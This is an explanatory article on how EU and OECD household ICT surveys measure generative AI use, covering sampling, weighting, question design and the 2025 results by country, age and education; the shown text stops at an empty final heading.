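# How OECD and Eurostat Household Surveys Measure People's Use of Generative AI

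## What are household ICT surveys, and why did the EU-wide one ask about generative AI only in 2025?

Household ICT surveys are official sample surveys of how people use information and communication technologies (ICT). Interviewers ask whether a household has the internet at home, how often its members go online, what they buy there, and whether they deal with public authorities through a website. Each country's national statistical office runs its own survey, and in Europe these are combined into one annual survey. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, writes a standard set of questions each year, called the model questionnaire. The national offices translate it, interview a sample of residents and send Eurostat the answers. Eurostat (2024) dates the first round to 2002. The survey also covers Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and EU candidate countries.

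The EU-wide survey first covered generative AI tools in 2025. These are programs such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Midjourney that produce text, images, code or video on request. Nearly one in three people had used one, according to Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026). ChatGPT had been available for more than two years by then. The procedure that statisticians and lawmakers follow to put the survey together caused most of the delay, but it also gives the figures much of their value.

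### Who answers

Anyone aged 16 to 74 who lives in a private household can be selected for the survey, but nobody can volunteer. The law behind the survey, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1700* (2019), requires national offices to draw people or households at random, with a known probability of selection. They usually draw from the population register. Most offices use stratified random sampling, which means they first divide the population into groups, for instance by region, and then draw at random within each group.

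National samples run to a few thousand people. Luxembourg planned to draw 7,000 people directly from its register for 2026, without grouping them first, according to STATEC's *Survey on Internet use by households and individuals*. Greece's statistics office, ELSTAT, interviewed one member of each of 3,440 households in 2025, according to its *Survey on the Use of Information and Communication Technologies*. In Ireland, 4,034 people answered the detailed questions from the Central Statistics Office (CSO) that year.

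Sources disagree on how many people the survey covers across the EU. Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026) gives around 330,000 respondents for 2025. Andrea Attwenger, who handles the household survey at Eurostat, put the number at almost 200,000 in Eurostat's podcast *How do people and companies in Europe use the internet* (2023). Eurostat's documentation counts 332 million individuals as "surveyed" in 2023, which must be the population the sample represents. The 330,000 looks like that figure with three zeros missing. It would also mean an average of some 12,000 respondents per member state, far above the Irish and Greek numbers, although bigger countries interview more people. About 200,000 is the safer figure, though either would be a very large sample for a survey.

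People answer the survey in a home interview, by telephone or online. Ireland uses both the web and the telephone, while Luxembourg uses only the telephone. Eurostat says the survey takes 10 to 25 minutes, depending on how much a person does online.

### From answers to a national figure

Respondents do not all represent the same number of people, so a raw count of answers would be misleading. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2182* (2024), which sets the technical rules for the 2025 survey, therefore requires national offices to send a weight, or "grossing up factor", for every respondent. This weight is in effect the number of residents the respondent represents.

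Take an invented country with 1 million residents aged 16 to 29 and 3 million aged 30 to 74. Its office interviews 1,000 people from each group. Each younger respondent then carries a weight of 1,000 and each older one a weight of 3,000. Suppose that 600 of the younger and 100 of the older respondents have used a generative AI tool. The raw share is 700 out of 2,000, or 35%. The weighted share is much lower:

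(600 × 1,000 + 100 × 3,000) ÷ (1,000 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 3,000) = 22.5%

Every use rate in these statistics is the share of a stated population that used a generative AI tool in the reference period, which is the time an answer covers. Statisticians calculate it by dividing the sum of the users' weights by the sum of everyone's weights.

Offices also use weights to make up for people who refuse to answer or can't be reached. If too few young men answer, those who do can count for more. This works well for traits the office knows about everyone, such as age or region, but badly if, among young men in the same region, those who answer are keener on technology than those who don't answer.

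Chance error is a smaller worry, and the law puts a ceiling on it. The ceiling applies to the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value. With *p* for the estimated share and *N* for the number of residents aged 16 to 74 in millions, it must not exceed

√( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (400√*N* + 1,300) )

For a country with 9 million people in that age range, the bracket with *N* comes to 2,500, so the standard error for a share of 50% must not exceed one percentage point. At that limit, the true value would lie within about two points of the estimate in 95 samples out of 100. For a country with 64 million, the bracket comes to 4,500, so a country with about seven times the population needs less than twice the sample. The rule covers only the share of people who shopped online in the last year, but a national use rate for generative AI tools comes from the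 same respondents and should be about as precise.

### Binding in the EU, voluntary at the OECD

Regulation 2019/1700 covers seven fields of social statistics, among them employment, health and the use of ICT. It has applied to the ICT survey since 2021 and binds every member state directly. For ICT, each country must collect data every year and deliver them by 5 October. The law sets the list of variables, the population, the reference period and the deadlines. Eurostat notes that countries generally use the shared model questionnaire to meet these requirements, with occasional small differences in translation or question order.

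The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, publishes a model household survey with recommended questions and definitions, but doesn't run the survey itself. Countries may adopt the model, change it or ignore it, and they have no deadline to meet. Pierre Montagnier, an OECD statistician who took part in the same podcast as Attwenger, said the OECD makes heavy use of Eurostat's results and adds them to its own databases. The OECD can therefore build on a common questionnaire for its European members, but for the others it depends on the questions each national office chose to ask.

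A drawback of the binding approach is that all EU countries have to discuss a new compulsory question, and the Commission has to write it into law, before any interviewer can ask it.

### Two years from draft to interview

Planning for a survey starts about two years ahead, according to *Measuring how people use AI* (Attwenger, 2024), which uses the 2023 survey as its example. In 2021 Eurostat evaluated what data its users needed, and a task force and a working group discussed drafts with the countries. The working group approved the final questionnaire in February 2022. The Commission spent the next two quarters turning it into two legal acts: a delegated act, which lists the variables that countries must deliver, and an implementing act, which sets dates, definitions and file formats. This stage includes consultations, translations and a period in which the European Parliament and the Council,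 which represents member governments, can object. Interviews took place in the second quarter of 2023 and mostly covered the first quarter. Eurostat published the results that December.

| Stage | 2023 survey | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 2021 to February 2022 | March 2022 to February 2023 | 2023 |
| Implementing act | 1 August 2022 | 18 July 2023 | 2 September 2024 |
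| Interviews | Second quarter of 2023 | Second quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2025 |
| First results | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, too late for the 2023 survey to ask about it. The implementing act for the ICT survey must be in place at least six months before fieldwork, which meant by about the start of October 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1399* (2022) had already set the survey's content in August.

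ChatGPT came out while the 2024 survey was still being drafted. Attwenger's *EU Survey on the Use of ICT in Households and by Individuals* (2023), the model questionnaire for 2024, lists its drafts. The first dates from March 2022, and by 7 November 2022 the text had been through the task force and the working group. The next version, for a written consultation, is dated 8 December, eight days after ChatGPT's release, and the final one followed on 27 February 2023. The legal act came only in July, so the law would still have allowed a question on AI. The limit on the survey's length would apparently have allowed one too, since the questionnaire lists 128 mandatory variables and the ceiling is 139.

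Countries had already spent most of a year on the draft of the 2024 survey. Adding a question late would have required every country to agree within weeks, on a technology most of them had only just encountered. Attwenger also asks in the slides how much of the excitement was hype, a reasonable doubt in the winter of 2022. Eurostat's judgment that AI came too late for 2024 therefore seems fair. The closest topic to AI in the 2024 survey was virtual assistants, such as Siri or Alexa, which appeared in a module on internet-connected devices. Eurostat's parallel survey of businesses already had a module on AI in 2023.

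### Finding room for three questions

In response to the AI boom, the 2023 drafting round for the 2025 survey produced three questions: whether people had used generative AI tools, what users used them for, and non-users' main reason for not using them.

There are only three because Regulation 2019/1700 limits how much countries can be required to ask. The number of variables in each field can exceed the number that was compulsory in November 2019 by at most 5%. Attwenger gives the limit for the household ICT survey as 139 variables, which implies a starting point of 133. Those 139 have to cover everything from online shopping and e-government to the respondent's age and education.

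A survey question takes up one variable if respondents pick a single answer, and one variable per answer if they may tick several. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2515* (2024), which lists the variables for 2025, includes five for the three AI questions: one for use, three for the purposes and one for the main reason. Attwenger says the survey asks for a single reason because of the burden on respondents. If people could have ticked all five reasons, the AI questions would have needed nine variables. A comparable question in the same survey, on why people do not use an electronic identity card or login, allows several answers and takes up seven.

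The full 2025 list has 134 collected variables, so the longer version would just about have fitted. But ministries and researchers want many other subjects covered too, and Eurostat also has to repeat old questions to compare years. One way it makes room is to ask some questions only every second year. The 2024 questionnaire had 26 variables on internet-connected devices, which are missing from the 2025 list. That list has blocks on digital skills and privacy instead.

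### Austria's early start

National offices can add their own questions to the common survey, and some countries had begun to collect data on AI in 2024. Slovenia added a question that year, and Austria added a whole module, which Kuersten (2025) describes in detail in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence use in Austria, 2024*.

The Austrian finance ministry commissioned the module, and Statistics Austria, the national statistics office, attached it to the regular ICT survey. Between April and July 2024, 5,774 people aged 16 to 74 answered online or by telephone, a response rate of 42%. They answered questions about their own use of generative AI, their knowledge of AI, their view of its growing use, its usefulness in their profession and their fear of losing their job to it. The office adapted a definition from the European Parliament, removing the reference to "human-like capabilities".

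About 31% had used generative AI at least once. This measure is broader than the EU's, which covers only the last three months, so the figure and the 2025 results cannot be treated as one time series. Only 27% thought they knew much or very much about AI. More people were negative (45%) than positive (35%) about its increasing use in society, while 15% had no opinion and 5% had never heard of AI. People who claimed more knowledge tended to be more positive, from 13% of those who claimed very little to 70% of those who claimed very much. Young people, men and the highly educated were more likely to have used the tools and tended to view AI more positively.

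People who had never used generative AI could give several reasons, the option that Eurostat did without:

| Reason for never having used generative AI | Share of those who never had |
|---|---|
| No need | 85% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 49% |
| Did not know how to use the tools | 43% |
| Concerns about the quality of results | 40% |
| Ethical concerns | 38% |
| Legal concerns | 33% |
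| Did not know that the tools existed | 25% |
| Other | 20% |

A question that allowed only one answer would miss much of this. Half of these people worried about privacy, but 85% saw no need for the tools, so many of those who worried must have ticked "no need" as well. Given only one choice, they might have picked "no need" and left privacy out.

Statistics Austria did not have the time or money for cognitive tests, in which researchers check how people understand a question before the real interviews start. Instead, it looked at feedback from telephone interviewers and at how many answers were missing or undecided.

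Kuersten also compares the module with a survey by Google Austria and the Austrian trade association Handelsverband, which questioned 1,031 adults online in May 2025. The results for knowledge were almost identical, at 27% and 26%, but 70% of people in the Google survey had used an AI tool at least occasionally, more than twice the official 31%. The Google survey counted every kind of AI tool, took place a year later and reached only people who answer surveys online. Any of these differences could have raised its figure, but the two results alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

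## What exactly are people asked, and what counts as use?

The EU survey counts people as users of generative AI if they say they have used such a tool at least once in the last three months. Attwenger gives the three questions that Eurostat wrote for 2025, which run as follows in shortened form:

| Question | Who answers it | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Have you used any generative AI tools in the last three months? | People who were online in the last three months | Yes; no |
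| What did you use them for? | Users | Private purposes; professional purposes; formal education, such as school or university (tick all that apply) |
| What is your main reason for not using them? | Non-users who were online | No need; did not know they existed; did not know how to use them; concerns about privacy, security or safety; other (tick one) |

The first question is about using generative AI tools "to create content like text, images, programming code, or videos". It gives ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, LLaMA, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. An explanatory note adds that generative AI makes new content from available information and patterns learned from examples, and that it needs a prompt from the user. The prompt can be an instruction, a topic or a question.

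### Three people, three routes

A hypothetical bookkeeper in Cork used ChatGPT twice in March 2025, once to reword an email to a client and once to plan a holiday. In May she fills in the Irish version of the survey, CSO's *ICT Household Survey 2025* (2025). She says she goes online every day, then ticks the devices she uses and the things she does on the internet for private purposes. The AI question comes next, with the explanatory note underneath. She answers yes, ticks both private and professional purposes, and is not shown the question about reasons for not using AI.

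Her brother is also online every day but has never tried an AI tool. He answers no, skips the question about purposes and picks his main reason for not using AI tools. Their father last used the internet six months ago, so he is asked why he stays offline and gets no questions about AI. Under the European Commission's rules, the Irish office enters "not applicable" for him on all the AI variables.

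Skipping the father makes sense, since hardly anyone uses these tools without going online, but it also leaves him out of the statistics on why people don't use AI. In 2025, 9% of non-users said their main reason was not knowing the tools existed, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). The share would probably be higher if offline people were asked too.

In Luxembourg, STATEC's *ICT 2025* (2025) puts a national question about training in generative AI before the question on use. It has four possible answers: training from an employer or school, online training, teaching oneself by experimenting, and "No, I don't use AI". Anyone who picks the last one skips the question on use and is asked why they don't use the tools. Someone who has had no training and asked ChatGPT a single question in February could fairly pick that answer, since none of the others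 fits them well, even though they are a user under the EU definition. The filter may therefore lower Luxembourg's measured use rate, by an unknown amount.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1484* (2023), which governed the 2024 survey, required national offices to report how far they had followed the model questionnaire. They also had to report changes in questionnaire design that affect comparisons between countries or years.

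The examples also differ between countries. Ireland added Meta AI, Synthesia and Adobe Firefly to Eurostat's six, while Luxembourg added Claude, DeepSeek and Le Chat. Examples help people remember what they have used, so these differences can slightly affect the answers. Someone who has only used Meta AI will find it on the Irish list, but the closest example on Luxembourg's list is LLaMA, Meta's underlying model, which many Meta AI users won't have heard of.

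### Why not ask about AI in general?

AI filters spam, ranks search results and recommends videos, and most people who benefit from it don't notice it and have no choice about it. The ITU's slides *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* list this among the main difficulties. (The ITU, or International Telecommunication Union, is the UN agency for telecommunications.) Many products now contain AI or claim to, and it is hard to say where ordinary automation ends and AI begins.

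If interviewers asked "Have you used AI?", one person might say yes because their phone recognises their face, while another with the same phone might say no. The answers would depend as much on what people know about technology as on what they do with it. ITU's expert group report, *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025), reaches the same conclusion and warns that such broad questions can lead people to under-report their use.

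Eurostat therefore limited the question to conscious use. ITU's *Measuring AI Through Household Surveys* (2025) defines use as conscious when people know that they are using AI and have decided to use it. Using a generative AI tool usually meets both conditions, because someone has to open the tool and type a request.

This was a sensible choice for a survey with room for three questions. It shows who has deliberately taken up a new technology, which is what a ministry worried about digital divides most needs to know. It is much less informative about how many people come into contact with AI.

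Conscious use also requires knowing that a tool uses generative AI, and this awareness probably varies with age and education. Suppose two people click a button in their email program that drafts a reply. The one who knows that generative AI wrote the draft can answer yes, while the other will probably answer no. Part of any gap in reported use between well-educated and less-educated people could therefore come from differences in recognising AI.

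### Borderline cases

Even with the examples and the note, it is often unclear what counts:

| What someone did in the last three months | Does it count as use in 2025? |
|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT to write a wedding speech | Yes |
| Asked ChatGPT which plants survive frost | Yes, according to the note, but they may not think of this as creating content |
| Had Copilot shorten a report inside a word processor | Yes, if they recognise it as generative AI |
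| Read an AI summary at the top of a page of search results | Unclear |
| Told an AI agent to book a train ticket | Unclear |
| Watched a film that a streaming service recommended | No |

The search summary is probably the most common unclear case. Someone types a query and the software writes new text in reply, which matches the note's description of generative AI. But they wanted ordinary search results and may not have chosen to use AI, so this isn't conscious use. Respondents don't know about the conscious-use principle and have to decide for themselves whether to count search summaries. Attwenger acknowledges the problem and lists AI-powered search and AI assistants among the things the question may miss.

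These cases are likely to become more common. The EU Kids Online project surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 20 European countries and reported that generative AI is increasingly present in search, social media and creative apps, according to Media & Learning's *New EU Kids Online report on children’s use of generative AI* (2026). Adults use many of the same services. If people move from separate chatbots to AI inside other products, the measured use rate could level off while actual use keeps growing.

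Agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or shopping, raise a different problem. Their users know they are using AI, but the result is a ticket or a parcel, and few people would call that creating content.

Translation programs are another unclear case. According to the ITU subgroup's comparison of national questions, the Austrian module on AI names DeepL, a translation service, as an example of a tool that generates content. Eurostat's list has no translation service. An Austrian who uses AI only to translate letters could therefore count as a user in the national module but answer no to the EU question.

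### Once in three months or ten times a day

The Eurostat survey counts a bookkeeper who used ChatGPT twice the same as a programmer who has it open all day. Two countries could both report a use rate of 40% even if most users in one rely on the tools daily and most users in the other have tried them once. The survey records how often people use the internet, in four steps from several times a day to less than once a week, but it has no such variable for AI. Austria's module does ask how often people used AI tools.

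A separate EU opinion poll, the Special Eurobarometer on the Digital Decade, suggests how much the EU use rate misses by not reflecting how often people use generative AI. In February and March 2026, around 40% of people said they used it at least weekly, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026). Among existing users, 69% said they had increased their use over the past year. Someone who went from monthly to daily use would not raise the EU use rate, because they already counted as a user.

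The poll's 40% weekly share is also higher than the 33% who reported any use in the last three months in the household survey a year earlier. The weekly share should be smaller, because anyone who uses a tool weekly has also used it in the last three months. Growth over the year may explain the difference, but the two surveys also differ in their samples and wording, so comparing the figures does not show that nearly all users are weekly users.

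### Use that people forget or hide

Occasional users have to rely on memory more than daily users do to answer the first question correctly. Some will forget that they once asked a chatbot for a recipe. Others will remember it but get the date wrong, and report use from Christmas in a May interview. Forgetting lowers the measured use rate and misdating raises it, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

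The reference period set in law also differs from the one in the question. The European Commission chose the first quarter of 2025, but the question covers "the last 3 months" and the interviews took place in the second quarter. The two periods are the same for someone who answered on 1 April but hardly overlap for someone who answered on 30 June. This makes little difference for a stable habit such as online banking. But if the use of generative AI was growing by, say, one percentage point a month, interviews in late June would give a rate almost three points higher than interviews in early April. A country that did most of its interviews in June would then appear to have slightly higher use than one that finished in April.

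People may also hide their use, especially at work or school. Attwenger says purposes can overlap when people use AI without permission, and lets respondents decide what to tick. A student who had ChatGPT write an essay against the rules might tick education, private purposes or both. Ticking only private purposes would distort the breakdown by purpose but not the use rate. If she denies using AI at all, she isn't counted as a user and then has to invent a reason for not using it.

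People who use generative AI seem more likely to deny it on the telephone, with a parent or colleague in earshot, than on a web form. Countries interview people in different ways, so this too could distort comparisons between countries. The survey has no question about permission, so nobody can use it to estimate how much use people conceal.

Cognitive tests could settle some of these doubts by asking people what they take "create content" to mean, or whether they thought of search summaries when they answered. But the ITU subgroup still listed such tests as future work in August 2025, after the EU interviews had ended, and Austria also ran its module without them. Deciding what counts as use in borderline cases therefore depends on the question's wording, because there is little evidence of how respondents understand it.

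### What changes in 2026 and 2027

The Commission has since issued the legal acts for the next two rounds: the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1322* (2025) for 2026 and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1864* (2026) for 2027. The three purposes stay the same, but other parts change:

| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey | 2027 survey |
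|---|---|---|---|
| Description of use | Generative AI tools used to create content | Same as 2025 | Generative AI tools, with no mention of creating content |
| Codes for use | Ticked, not ticked | Yes, no, not stated | Ticked, not ticked |
| Reasons for not using | One main reason out of five | Any of six | Any of six |
| Ethical concerns on the list | No | Yes | Yes |

The wording that interviewers read out comes from the model questionnaire and its national versions, not from these acts. The regulations name no tools, and the examples can change while the legal description stays the same. The 2025 act even lists the codes "ticked" and "not ticked" for a question that people answered with yes or no.

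From 2026, non-users can select several reasons for not using generative AI instead of only their main one, so the results are not directly comparable with those for 2025. In 2025, Eurostat found that 64% of non-users gave having no need as their main reason, 14% did not know how to use the tools, 9% did not know about them, 7% had concerns about privacy, security or safety, and about 6% had some other reason. Those shares add up to 100%, whereas the total from 2026 can be far higher.

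Privacy concerns will probably seem to jump in 2026. About half of the Austrians who had never used generative AI cited privacy in 2024, when they could give several reasons. A rise in the EU figure from 7% to 40%, for example, wouldn't mean that Europeans had become more worried. The new option also mentions data protection, which could raise the figure a little further.

There is no earlier EU figure for ethical concerns because the 2025 list of reasons did not include them. People with such concerns had to choose "other" or give a different reason. The European Commission's examples of ethical concerns are perpetuating stereotypes, a lack of accountability and the unauthorised use of intellectual property. The new list still has no option for doubts about the quality of the results or for legal concerns, both of which are on the Austrian list.

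The use rate should be comparable between 2025 and 2026 if the national questions stayed the same. The 2026 rules have a code for people who gave no answer. The 2025 rules had none, so a statistical office could have recorded a missing answer as "not ticked" and counted the person as a non-user. This would affect the comparison only if many people left the question blank.

The 2027 change could matter more because it affects the main figure. Without the words about creating content, the definition more clearly covers people who use a chatbot to look something up or an agent to book a trip. The new description is probably better because it is closer to how people use these tools now. But if national offices shorten their questions to match, some people who would have said no in 2026 will say yes in 2027 without having changed what they do. The use rate would then rise partly because of the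 wording.

The rise might be small, since asking a question already counts as a prompt under the 2025 note. A national office could measure it by giving the old question to a random half of its 2027 sample and the new one to the other half. Apart from chance error, the difference between the two rates would be the effect of the wording.

The reasons people give for not using AI could also change in 2027, even though the six options stay the same. Only non-users answer that question, and a broader definition of use would count some of them as users. The remaining non-users would be those who avoid the tools more completely, and their reasons may differ from those of non-users in 2026.

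## What did the first European results show by country, age and education?

In 2025, 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used a generative AI tool in the previous three months. As of early December 2026, this is still the latest EU-wide figure. Countries had to deliver their 2026 data by 5 October, but Eurostat's table contained only 2025 results when Watanabe (2026) downloaded it on 26 October for *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*. Eurostat published the first 2025 results on 16 December 2025, so the 2026 figures may follow in mid-December.

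### Five countries with 2026 results

Some national statistics offices publish before Eurostat does. Spain's rate of AI use rose to 54.8%, according to the national statistics institute INE's *Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación* (2026). Finland's reached 58%, according to Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026), and Norway's 69%, according to NRK's *Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026). In Latvia, more than half of internet users use AI, according to the statistics office CSP's *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026). In Portugal, more than half the population aged 16 to 74 now uses it, according to Observador's *Mais de metade da população entre os 16 e os 74 anos* (2026).

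| Country | Who the figure covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Everyone aged 16 to 79 | 54% | 69% |
| Finland | Everyone aged 16 to 89 | 41% | 58% |
| Spain | Everyone aged 16 to 74 | 37.9% | 54.8% |
| Portugal | Everyone aged 16 to 74 | 38.7% | More than 50% |
| Latvia | Internet users | 35.1% | 58.2% |

Only the figures for Spain and Portugal cover the same population as the EU rate. Finland's 2025 rate was 41%, but it is 46% in Eurostat's table, which leaves out people over 74. Latvia's figures cover only internet users. Eurostat's 2025 rate for Latvia, which includes people who are offline, was 33.4%. If the share of people online was the same in 2026 as in 2025, Latvia's 2026 figure would be equivalent to about 55% of everyone, online or not.

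The legal description of use stayed the same in 2026, so most of the growth should be real. A rise of 15 to 17 percentage points across the EU would take its rate to just under 50%. This estimate is rough because the five countries don't include Germany, France and Italy, which carry the most weight in the EU average.

Older people account for much of the growth. Use among young people had less room to rise, and about nine in ten Norwegians aged 16 to 24 now use the tools. Among Latvian internet users aged 55 to 64, use tripled from 12.1% to 36.8%. Norway's biggest increase, 23 percentage points, was among people aged 75 to 79, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *SSB*. Private use also grew faster than work use. In Spain, private use rose from 30.2% to 48.7% of the population, while work use rose from 17.9% to 27.6%.

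### From Denmark to Romania

Denmark had the highest rate of generative AI use in the EU in 2025, at 48.4%, followed by Estonia and Malta at about 47% and Finland at 46%. Romania had the lowest, at 17.8%, followed by Italy at 20% and Bulgaria at 23%. Among the non-EU countries in the survey, Eurostat reports rates of 56% for Norway and 47% for Switzerland. Turkey's rate was 17%.

The order of the top countries means little. The law's precision rule allows a standard error of about one point for a country of Denmark's size, so Denmark's lead of less than two points over Estonia could easily be chance. The 30-point gap between Denmark and Romania is too large to be chance.

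Cyprus reached 44.2% and Greece 44.1%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025). Both rates are more than twice Italy's, so the results also don't follow a simple north-south divide.

### Age and sex

Use varied most by age. In the EU, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI tools, against 7% of those aged 65 to 74. Among people aged 25 to 64, the rate was 33%, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

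Young people's use of generative AI also varies widely between countries. Business Forum's *Eurostat* (2026) reports that 83.5% of Greeks aged 16 to 24 used the tools, compared with 44.1% of Romanians the same age, which is about the rate for Greeks of all ages. But the gap between young people and the population as a whole is relatively larger in Romania than in the EU. In *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, a comparison of Denmark and Romania, Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) calculate that young Romanians' rate was 2.5 times the national rate, compared with 2.0 times for the EU.

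The gap between men (35%) and women (30%) is much smaller. In Spain it narrowed from 4.0 percentage points in 2025 to 1.1 in 2026. In Finland, however, 62% of men and just over half of women used the tools in 2026. Finnish men and women with higher education used them about equally, so the gap is among people with less schooling.

### Do teenagers raise the low-education figure?

Use rises with education, from 22% of people with a low level to 26% with a medium level and 49% with a high level. The gap between the low and medium levels is surprisingly small, probably in part because of how Eurostat classifies people.

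Eurostat classifies people by the highest level of education they have completed. "Low" means lower secondary school or less, "medium" means upper secondary school or a vocational course after it, and "high" means higher education. A 17-year-old preparing for university is therefore in the low group with a 60-year-old who left school at 14. The two probably differ greatly in their use of AI. In Spain, INE found that 78.6% of students had used it in 2025, compared with 8.3% of pensioners.

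Watanabe's country data show where this matters most:

| 2025 | Everyone | Low education | High education |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 32.7% | 22.3% | 49.0% |
| Estonia | 46.6% | 47.6% | 54.7% |
| Czechia | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.8% |
| Lithuania | 36.9% | 44.0% | 53.9% |
| Latvia | 33.4% | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| Greece | 44.1% | 18.9% | 66.4% |
| Portugal | 38.7% | 14.6% | 63.4% |
| Romania | 17.8% | 10.0% | 41.0% |

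In Estonia, Czechia, Lithuania and Latvia, people with a low education used AI more than the population as a whole. Watanabe suggests this is because many of them are still pupils, but did not test the explanation. Very few Czech adults lack an upper secondary qualification, so pupils make up much of the country's low-education group. In Portugal, older people who left school early outnumber the pupils in that group.

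The Spanish figures give a rough idea of how much people using AI for formal education affect the gap between education levels. Of people who had completed only lower secondary school, 24.3% had used AI and 13.5% had used it for formal education, so more than half of the users in this group were using it to study. Leaving out those who used it for formal education lowers the group's rate to 12.5% (10.8 users among the remaining 86.5 of every 100 people). Doing the same for people with a master's degree or similar lowers their rate from 56.1% to 46.1%. They were 2.3 times as likely to have used AI as the lower secondary group before the adjustment and 3.7 times as likely after it.

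The method is crude, because it removes students who use AI but keeps those who don't. It also removes some adults, since 13.5% of employed Spaniards said they had used AI for formal education. But the effect is so large that these flaws are unlikely to explain all of it.

A better check is to compare education levels within an age group. Eurostat's table has categories for this, as its description in *Individuals*, from the European Institute for Gender Equality, shows, and the one for ages 25 to 64 leaves out nearly all school pupils. Lucau and colleagues used these categories for Denmark and Romania and found that use still rose with education. The gap therefore also exists among adults, and it is probably wider than 49% against 22% suggests, because those figures include pupils.

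Watanabe's main finding is that the education gap in AI use is smaller than the gap in internet use was at a similar stage of adoption. In Spain, 36.6% of people were online in 2003, close to the share who used AI in 2025. The gap between people with high and low education was 56 percentage points for internet use in 2003 and 30 points for AI use in 2025. Across the 16 countries that Watanabe could match in this way, the median gap was 56.4 points for the internet and 28.6 for AI.

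But education levels have risen since the 2000s, and when Watanabe accounted for this in the matching, the difference between the internet and AI gaps shrank from about 28 points to 10 or 11, based on only seven or eight countries. The comparison also leaves out countries where the internet spread early, such as Germany and Sweden. The AI gap still looks smaller, but how much smaller is uncertain.

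### A percentage of whom?

Many apparent contradictions between published figures arise because the figures are percentages of different groups. Eurostat's table gives percentages of three groups: all individuals, people who used the internet in the last three months, and people who used generative AI in those three months.

Private use is an example. In the EU, 25.1% of everyone had used the tools for private purposes. Since 32.7% had used them at all, the share of users is 25.1 ÷ 32.7, or about 77%. The same division works for the other purposes and for young people, whose rates come from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus youth among top AI users as generative tools surge in 2025* (2026):

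| Purpose | Of everyone aged 16 to 74 | Of users aged 16 to 74 | Of everyone aged 16 to 24 | Of users aged 16 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 25.1% | 77% | 44.2% | 69% |
| Work | 15.1% | 46% | 15.8% | 25% |
| Formal education | 9.4% | 29% | 39.3% | 62% |
| Any use | 32.7% | 100% | 63.8% | 100% |

The shares of users add up to 152% because people could tick several purposes. If every user ticked at least one of the three purposes, between 26% and 52% of users ticked more than one. The share is 26% if all of those people ticked three, and 52% if they all ticked two.

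The last two columns explain why Eurostat puts young people's use of AI for education at 62% and data.europa.eu puts it at roughly 40%. Both figures come from the same survey, but the 62% is a share of young people who use AI, while the 40% is a share of all young people.

Eurostat's article says, confusingly, that "over 50% of people" in the main working-age groups use generative AI for work. This must mean over 50% of generative AI users, because only 33% of all people aged 25 to 64 had used it for any purpose. About a fifth of everyone in that age range had used it for work.

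The age gap in work use depends on whether the percentages cover everyone or only people who use generative AI. About the same share of all young people (15.8%) and of the general population (15.1%) use it for work. Among users, the share is much lower for young people, at 25% against 46%, since many of them are still studying.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) converts the 46.1% of users who use generative AI for work into roughly 15% of "working-age Europeans". That group covers ages 16 to 74, including many pupils and pensioners, so the 15% figure understates use among people with jobs. In Spain, 17.9% of people overall used it for work in 2025, compared with 26.1% of people with a job.

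### Ireland's two rates

Eurostat puts generative AI use in Ireland at 44.9% for 2025, while CSO's *Generative AI* puts it at 42%. The CSO figure should be the higher one, because it is a share of internet users and so leaves out non-users who are offline. In Spain, for example, the rate is 37.9% of everyone and 39.3% of internet users.

The Irish figure is lower because it has no upper age limit. Among internet users aged 75 and over, only 9% of men and 2% of women had used the tools. Even if everyone under 75 were online, this older group would have to make up about 7% of Irish internet users to lower the rate from 44.9% to 42%. That seems a little high because many people in this age group are offline, so different weighting or a later revision may also explain part of the gap.

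The CSO changes the denominator again when it reports what people use AI for. Among AI users, 69% used it for private purposes, 50% for work and 28% for education. These figures are comparable with the EU's 77%, 46% and 29%, which are also shares of users, but not with its 25.1%, 15.1% and 9.4%, which are shares of the population.

### Why most people had not used the tools

Most non-users in the EU (64%) saw no need for generative AI tools, compared with 54% in Ireland. Irish non-users were more likely not to know how to use the tools (20%, compared with 14% across the EU) and to have concerns about privacy, security or safety (19%, compared with 7%).

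Irish women were more likely than Irish men to have such concerns (24% versus 13%). This may help explain why the gap in AI use between men and women is wider in Ireland, where 47% of men and 37% of women online had used it.

People who are offline were not asked this question. In Spain they made up about 6% of everyone who had not used AI in 2025. If all of them had been unaware of the tools, and the other non-users had answered like the EU average, the unaware share would rise from 9% to between 14% and 15%. The missing answers could therefore noticeably change the shares for the less common reasons, but "no need" would still be the most common.

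Many users also have reservations. According to HTN, 39% in the Special Eurobarometer of early 2026 named privacy or data protection as a barrier to using generative AI more. Eurostat's 7% covers only non-users who gave this as their main obstacle.

### Why countries differ

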